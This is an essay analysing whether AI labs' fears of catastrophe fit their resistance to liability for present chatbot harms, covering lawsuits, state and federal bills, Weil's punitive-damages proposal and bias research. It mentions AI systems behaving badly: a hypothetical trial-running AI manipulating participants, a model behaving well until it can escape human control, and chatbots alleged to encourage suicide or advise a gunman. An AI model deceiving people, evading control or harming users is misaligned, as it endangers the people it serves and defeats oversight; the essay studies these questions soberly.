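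Another proposal in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Chatbot Response Liability Act* (2026), dealt directly with compensation. It would bar a company that runs a chatbot from disclaiming liability if the chatbot's misleading or harmful information causes financial loss or bodily harm. The public quarrel between OpenAI and Anthropic was over other bills.

OpenAI has also supported rules to protect children. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom that it "strongly supports" SB 1119, a California bill on children's safety with companion chatbots. By May it had also endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill. This support makes it hard to argue that OpenAI ignores present harm altogether, but a company can want clear rules for its products and still contest every claim for damages.

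### The lawsuits

OpenAI has contested liability in court. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company in San Francisco. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and blamed the harm at least partly on his misuse of ChatGPT, which its terms did not allow minors to use without a parent's consent. It also said that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times. By then the company had introduced parental controls. Others have since sued OpenAI, including the family of a school shooting victim, which alleges that ChatGPT advised the gunman on firearms and timing.

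Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Character.AI's founders had left Google to start the company and returned to Google in 2024 under a licensing deal. Google said that the two companies were separate and that it had no role in designing or managing Character.AI's technology. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, without publishing the terms.

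Neither company's conduct reveals much about its leaders' beliefs. Defence lawyers normally raise every available argument, and a company that felt morally responsible might still deny legal fault to avoid encouraging more suits. Companies also settle to escape publicity or an unfavourable precedent. The cases do show that neither company volunteered to pay. The best-known suits against Anthropic have been about copyright, so it has had fewer chances to show what it thinks it owes an injured user.

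### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In June 2026 Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Anthropic was also promoting its own proposals to legislators, and on 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill based on them. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

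Independent evaluators would have assessed the labs and their models. The labs could have paid them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have had to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. In 2024 Anthropic had told California that 72 hours was too short a deadline for developers to report safety incidents.

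The override of state law that Nathan Calvin criticised could matter a great deal for liability, because people in the United States mostly sue over injuries under state law. If Congress overrode only state rules about testing and publishing safety plans, a family's negligence claim would survive. A vaguely worded override could let a developer argue, perhaps successfully, that the claim was no longer valid. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic conceded its wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

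In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by two members of the House of Representatives. He argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have won. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had shared the text with only a few congressional offices, which wanted to see its ideas in legislative form. The text left out some things that Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law.

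Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejected that defence. He wrote that people who circulate a bill are understood to be asking for what it contains, so Anthropic seemed content with a compromise that he would not accept. The draft is useful evidence because Anthropic did not write it for the public. The company's private request was more modest than its public warnings, even on catastrophe, the harm it says it cares about most. But drafters of legislation often ask for what they think can pass, and Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill represented proposals the company had been advocating since June.

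### How much a position costs

A company's stance on a bill costs it roughly the amount it stands to lose multiplied by how much the stance changes the odds of that loss. Suppose the shield in SB 3444 was worth $2 billion to Anthropic, and Anthropic's opposition cut the chance of the shield becoming law from 5% to 3%. Opposing it would have cost Anthropic $40 million on average, less than half a day's revenue in 2026. The true figures are unknown, but the shield clearly had little chance of becoming law. Cunningham himself wrote in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief for developers. The Secure AI Project, which campaigned for SB 3261, said that 90% of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Anthropic could therefore oppose the shield at little expense and look better than its main rival.

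Amodei took a greater risk with his letter of August 2024. Much of the industry was fighting SB 1047, the bill was about to pass, and he was writing to the governor, who could veto it. The liability clause would have applied to Anthropic too. It might also have helped the company, because tying liability to the quality of safety plans would have hurt careless rivals more. Even if he took that into account, Amodei was asking for a legal risk that his company would not otherwise have faced, at a time when his opinion could have affected the outcome.

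OpenAI supported the liability shield in SB 3444 even though the shield was unpopular and unlikely to pass. Its willingness to risk its reputation for a small chance of protection suggests that it valued the protection highly, though it may have underestimated the outrage. When the outrage came, OpenAI dropped the shield and endorsed independent audits, which Transformer thought was the first time it had done so for a state bill. OpenAI may have come to take the danger more seriously, or it may have decided that the shield was no longer worth the bad publicity.

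None of the labs therefore fits neatly into the supposed split between future and present harm. Anthropic comes closest, since it has argued for liability for catastrophe but has accepted only fines and reporting duties for harm to children. OpenAI resisted liability for both, and for a few weeks in 2026 it backed more protection from liability for disasters than for individual deaths. Google has said too little about catastrophe to classify, beyond its objections to SB 1047. Under the bills the labs have endorsed since 2025, a violation would probably bring a fine of a few million dollars at most, whatever kind of harm the bill addresses.

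## Why belief in extreme risk might not extend to present harm

Someone could sincerely fear extreme risk and still be reluctant to pay for present harm, for at least five reasons, some much better than others. Critics often take the labs' reluctance as a sign that their fear of catastrophe is insincere.

### The scale of the danger

The simplest reason is that slightly reducing an extreme risk can save more lives on average than eliminating a present harm. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and chatbots contribute to 1,000 deaths a year. A team that lowered the 5% chance to 4.995% would save 0.005% of 8 billion people on average, or 400,000 lives. That is 400 times as many as a team that prevented every chatbot death for a year.

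The conclusion does not depend on the exact figure of 5%, which nobody knows how to measure. If the true chance were 0.05%, the expected toll would still be 4 million. Anyone can make a tiny probability look important by multiplying it by a large enough number, but people who accept anything close to these numbers have good reason to put their best researchers on catastrophe first and write frameworks that leave lesser harms to other staff.

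The argument is much weaker as a reason not to compensate people for harm. Researchers' time is scarce, so an hour spent on one danger is an hour lost to another, but compensating a family mostly takes money. To justify refusing, a believer has to say that the money would otherwise make catastrophe less likely. If $10 million of safety research lowered the chance of extinction by just one in 8 billion, it would save one life on average, and most believers think that research does far better than that. But the same reasoning would excuse the company from almost any payment, including its rent. Compensation is also a debt to a particular person, and a debtor can't normally cancel a debt by finding a better use for the money.

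The argument might still work if payments were large enough to slow the lab's safety work, but one settlement suggests that they would have to be enormous. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That was more than its $1.2 billion revenue for the first half of the year, yet it kept training more capable models. At its average revenue rate in the first half of 2026, it would have taken in the same sum in about 17 days. The case was about copyright, so it doesn't show how Anthropic would treat an injured user, and investors' money made the payment easier to bear.

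Claims over individual deaths are much smaller. Google and Character.AI did not publish the terms of their settlement with families, but American regulators value a life at about $10 million, a figure cited in AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), where Weil says court awards tend to be a little lower. Anthropic took in $10 million about every two hours and forty minutes in the first half of 2026, so a hundred payments of that size would have equalled 11 days' revenue.

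Liability could slow a lab in other ways. One payment might invite thousands of weaker claims, fear of lawsuits might delay useful products, and a lab that paid voluntarily would fall behind rivals that didn't. The last worry resembles Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause commitment, but a law requiring every lab to pay would remove that disadvantage.

### Courts and disasters nobody can pay for

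Someone who believes in extreme risk might also leave present harm to the courts, which can deal with it. If a chatbot injures somebody, the family can sue and the company can pay. But no company could pay for a pandemic, and nobody would survive an extinction to bring a lawsuit. On this reasoning, only rules that apply in advance are useful against catastrophe, so a person with limited political influence should use it to push for those rules.

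Gabriel Weil, the Touro University law professor who criticised the Illinois liability shield, accepts much of this. He works on tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts. His law review article *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. He told AXRP that insurance policies currently top out at around $10 billion, which at $10 million a life would cover about 1,000 deaths. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to keep it from getting bigger.

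But Weil draws the opposite conclusion about lawsuits over smaller harms. Because nobody can collect damages after the worst disasters, he wants courts to charge companies for the risk of those disasters earlier, in cases where victims can still collect.

Weil's proposal has two parts. The first is that courts would apply strict liability to advanced AI, as they do to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Under negligence, the usual standard, a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. According to *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil's summary of his article, not releasing the system does not count as such a precaution. Similarly, a court hearing a car accident case will consider whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people.

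Weil would also have courts award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, when a small harm could easily have been a disaster. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted the system to deceive anyone. A more capable system with the same flaw might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Weil would make the responsible company pay both for the side effects and for taking that larger risk.

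In the podcast, Weil imagines a system that has a 0.01% chance of causing a million deaths and a 0.0001% chance of causing human extinction. The expected deaths are 100 from the smaller disaster and 8,000 from extinction. Valued at $10 million each, the 8,100 deaths come to $81 billion. If the company could expect ten small accidents that revealed the danger, courts would have to award about $8.1 billion in punitive damages for each one to make the company bear the whole risk. Nearly all of that sum comes from the chance of extinction, which nobody can measure.

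A company that expected such awards would have to count a catastrophe as a financial risk, even though it could never pay for one. It might then hold back a model until researchers had better tools to understand it. Weil would leave that decision to the labs because they know more than regulators do, but he would also require them to buy more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A lab that underestimated the risk would then have to persuade a more cautious insurer before it could go ahead.

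If Weil is right, people who fear catastrophe have a strong reason to want courts to take present harm seriously. In its July 2024 letter on California's SB 1047, Anthropic said that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, but it preferred liability after a catastrophe to enforcement before one. It thought this should appeal even to people who doubted the danger, since they could skip the precautions at their own peril. Skipping them would also endanger other people. Weil replied to Anthropic that nobody can impose liability after an extinction, and that a developer could follow every known best practice in such an immature field and still cause a disaster. He wrote that if Anthropic was serious about its fears, it should support punitive damages in cases that came close to catastrophe.

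The proposal depends on small accidents happening much more often than catastrophes. With insurance of $10 billion and 1,000 small accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages could make companies bear the full cost of disasters worth up to $10 trillion, or a million deaths. With only ten, the limit falls to $100 billion, or 10,000 deaths. At $10 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people come to $80 quadrillion, so covering extinction would require 8 million smaller accidents for every extinction, or 80,000 with the $1 trillion of insurance that Weil assumed in his article. Lower damages might still make a company more careful, but they could not make it bear the full cost of risking everyone's life. Weil accepts that if these smaller accidents are rare, governments may have to approve AI systems before release, as they do with drugs.

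Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents that get them sued without reducing the larger danger. Weil would therefore base punitive damages on how much the best way of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the larger danger. For example, a chatbot might encourage a suicidal user because its developer trained it to please people. If the developer could prevent this only by making models follow its intentions more reliably, the same work might help control a much more powerful system, and a court could justify heavy damages. If a simple filter for conversations about suicide would have been enough, the case has little to do with catastrophe. Fear of extreme risk is therefore a reason to accept liability for only some present harms, mainly those in which a model did something its developer was trying to prevent.

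There are also honest reasons to oppose the plan. Current law allows punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and courts have never based them on disasters that did not happen. Juries would have to choose between experts who disagree widely about the probability of extinction. Weil thinks juries' errors would not matter much if they did not consistently lean one way, but a single bad verdict could still bankrupt a careful lab and leave its less careful rivals in business. Developers might also move to countries with weaker laws. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. Weil disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), and he was still promoting his plan in early 2026 (Harvard College, 2026).

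A lab could therefore reject Weil's plan and still fear catastrophe. OpenAI's short-lived support for the Illinois liability shield, which would have started at 100 deaths, is harder to reconcile with that fear. At $10 million a life, damages for 100 deaths would be $1 billion, a tenth of what insurers might cover. Between 100 and about 1,000 deaths, the shield would have protected careless developers that could have compensated every family.

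### Doubt about what caused a death

A lab's leaders may also honestly doubt that their chatbot caused a particular death. People who die by suicide often have several troubles at once, and it is hard to know what any one of them would have done without a chatbot. Leaders can doubt this and still fear future systems, because someone who expects a much more capable AI to threaten humanity may think that present ones are too weak to do much damage.

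Critics can reply that the labs do not wait for proof when the danger is catastrophic. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk was low, although nobody had shown that it was high. But it makes sense to require more evidence before paying compensation than before taking precautions. Suppose 20 people die after conversations with a chatbot, and in each case there is a 10% chance that the chatbot made the difference. We would expect it to have caused about two of the deaths, which is enough reason to change it. Yet each family would probably lose in court, because people who sue normally have to show that their claim is more likely true than false. OpenAI could therefore introduce parental controls and deny that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death without contradicting itself.

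Doubt about particular cases is a poor reason to oppose liability in general. Even under strict liability, victims must prove that the product caused the injury. A lab that sincerely doubted most claims could still support a duty to pay for harm it had caused, then fight the weak cases and settle the strong ones. It would also have reason to want the evidence examined. A company that keeps its users' conversations has a much better record of what happened than exists for most road accidents, but families may not be able to afford the legal work of obtaining it.

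Some of the companies' arguments in court were about who was responsible for a death, not what caused it. OpenAI said that Raine had used ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and Google said that it had not designed or managed Character.AI's technology. Doubt about causation cannot explain support for the Illinois shield either, since a developer needs a shield only if it might have caused the disaster. Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for harmful manipulation, and a lab that takes that danger seriously should not be too quick to dismiss the claim that a chatbot influenced an unhappy teenager.

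### Safety staff, lawyers and lobbyists

The people who write safety frameworks usually do not answer lawsuits or negotiate over bills. Aleksander Madry's team drafted OpenAI's framework, while Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for the company in Illinois. At Anthropic, Hank Dempsey, who led state and local policy work, signed the company's July 2024 letter to California, and the head of state and local government relations criticized the Illinois shield (Munis). Lawyers have a professional duty to defend their client, and lobbyists tend to look for whatever will pass. A lab could therefore publish a framework written by people who fear catastrophe and also submit a harsh court filing written by people who have hardly thought about it.

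This would make OpenAI's conduct in Illinois less puzzling, if its lobbyists never consulted the safety researchers about a clause on mass deaths.

Division of labour can explain who wrote a letter, but not why nobody more senior changed it, since the lawyers, lobbyists and safety staff all answer to the same chief executive. At Anthropic these roles are clearly not fully separate. Dempsey's letter drew on the company's experience with its RSP, and Dario Amodei himself signed the follow-up letter to California's governor. He also put a great deal of business at risk in the dispute with the Pentagon. He evidently intervenes when he thinks a principle is at stake, so if an executive like him left a case about an injured user entirely to the lawyers, that would be evidence of his priorities.

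The explanation fits Google DeepMind best, because its parent company does the lobbying and defends the lawsuits. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg do not run Google, and they failed to win legal independence from it. They might think Google should compensate the families but be unable to make it do so. Google's conduct in court is therefore the weakest evidence in the record of what a lab's founders believe.

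Division of labour can also leave nobody responsible for noticing that the same flaw in training may lie behind both injuries to users and dangerous abilities. This could happen if safety researchers never read complaints from injured users and lawyers never see tests for dangerous abilities. Even if both groups did honest work, the company would then learn less from its accidents than Weil hopes.

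### Self-serving judgement

Sincere people may also misjudge what is fair when their own money is at stake. Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, economists at Carnegie Mellon University, studied this with colleagues in experiments based on a real road accident in Texas. A motorcyclist hit by a car was suing the driver for $100,000. The evidence was ambiguous because the driver had been drinking earlier in the day, nobody had seen the collision, and the motorcyclist may have been careless too.

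Each participant read the same 27 pages of testimony and other documents and played either the motorcyclist or the driver. Before negotiating, they privately guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a small reward for accuracy, and said what settlement they thought was fair. Each pair then had 30 minutes to agree, and both sides lost $5,000 in legal costs for every five minutes they took. If they failed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. The parties therefore had a strong reason to settle quickly unless they disagreed about what the case was worth.

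In the original 1993 experiment, researchers randomly assigned 80 undergraduates and 80 law students to play the motorcyclist or the driver, so nobody began with a personal stake in either role. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that the students playing the motorcyclist predicted an award $14,527 higher than those playing the driver did. The settlement they considered fair was $17,709 higher, a gap of more than half the actual award. Each side also remembered more of the arguments in its own favour.

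Babcock, Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer then tested whether the role caused the disagreement, in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Some participants learned their role before reading the file, and others only after reading it and making their judgements. The review by Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, reports that those who knew their role from the start were further apart in their judgements and less likely to settle. People therefore seem to take in evidence differently once they know which conclusion would suit them.

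The size of the effect is uncertain. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their role while reading. But the difference was much smaller than in the original, and the combined evidence favoured no effect on settlement.

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) asked half of 98 business students to list the weaknesses in their own case. The gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 among students who made the list and $21,783 among the others. Only 4% of the pairs who made the list failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had not helped. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune.

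Stark and Milyavsky found a limit to this remedy when they gave a version of the case, with the sums raised by half for inflation, to 468 law students playing the lawyers. Among students who did not list their weaknesses, the motorcyclist's lawyers predicted a judge's award $8,172 higher than the driver's lawyers did, and listing weaknesses removed that gap. But the gap between what the two sides considered a fair settlement fell only slightly, from $16,351 to $15,684. Students could see what a neutral judge would probably decide and still think their own side deserved more.

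That result may be the most relevant to the labs. Good lawyers can tell an executive what a jury is likely to award, but they may not change his feeling that the award would be unjust. Experience does not seem to solve the problem either. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) found biased ideas of fairness in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. A study of about 2,000 civil trials in California found that defendants wrongly turned down a settlement in 24% of cases and plaintiffs in 61%, but the average mistake cost defendants $1.14 million and plaintiffs $43,100.

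AI executives have far more at stake than students who play a defendant for half an hour. If a lab's leaders and a dead user's parents read the same conversation, the leaders may sincerely remember the places where the chatbot recommended a helpline, while the parents remember the rest. Fear of catastrophe would do little to correct this selective memory and might make it worse, because people who believe that their company's survival makes the world safer have an unselfish reason to think it should keep its money.

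The bias could also lead to more accidents. Landeo describes a theoretical model she built with two colleagues, in which defendants who expect courts to favour them spend less on preventing harm. The model predicts that limits on damages could also lead them to take less care. If the model applies to AI companies at all, a lab that honestly overestimated its chances in court would make its products more dangerous without meaning to.

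Self-serving judgement can explain almost any position after the fact, but it does predict that each lab will tend to see rules that suit it as fair. Anthropic wanted liability for catastrophe to depend on the quality of a company's safety plan when it had the oldest plan in the industry, and it later supported rules to protect children that would probably have burdened OpenAI more. OpenAI supported a liability shield that it could have qualified for mainly by publishing and following documents much like those it already produced. These positions fit the prediction, but there are only three of them, from two companies, and a lab cynically pursuing its own interests would have taken the same ones.

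Private emails might not distinguish a cynic from a biased believer either. A cynic knows he is protecting the company's money and may admit it to a colleague, but a biased believer would tell colleagues that the legal claim was unfair. Private papers are therefore better evidence of whether a founder fears catastrophe than of whether that fear affects his judgement when somebody sues.

### What each explanation predicts

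Each explanation leads to different expectations about how a lab run by sincere believers would treat liability.

| Explanation | What believers would do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Settle reasonable claims quickly and get back to work; support compensation rules that bind every lab | Long court fights over sums that are trivial beside revenue |
| Courts can handle present harm | Protect families' right to sue; press for advance rules on catastrophe, and perhaps for Weil's punitive damages | Support for a liability shield, or resistance to advance rules |
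| Doubt about causes | Fight weak cases, settle strong ones and share the records; accept a general duty to pay | Defences that do not depend on the cause, or a shield for harm the lab did cause |
| Division of labour | Leave cases to the lawyers, but change course when senior leaders take an interest | Founders who know the details and personally approve the hard line |
| Self-serving judgement | Accept liability in principle, but sincerely prefer rules under which the lab pays little | Support for a rule that would cost the lab more than its rivals |

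The clearest test of these explanations would be a bill that made every chatbot company pay for injuries its product had caused, but still required families to prove the cause. Believers who had set present harm aside because of its scale, the courts or doubt about causes would have little reason to oppose it. If division of labour were the explanation, the lobbyists might oppose the bill until the founders overruled them. Believers with self-serving judgement would say they supported the principle but would object to the details. The Chatbot Response Liability Act in Illinois comes fairly close to such a test.
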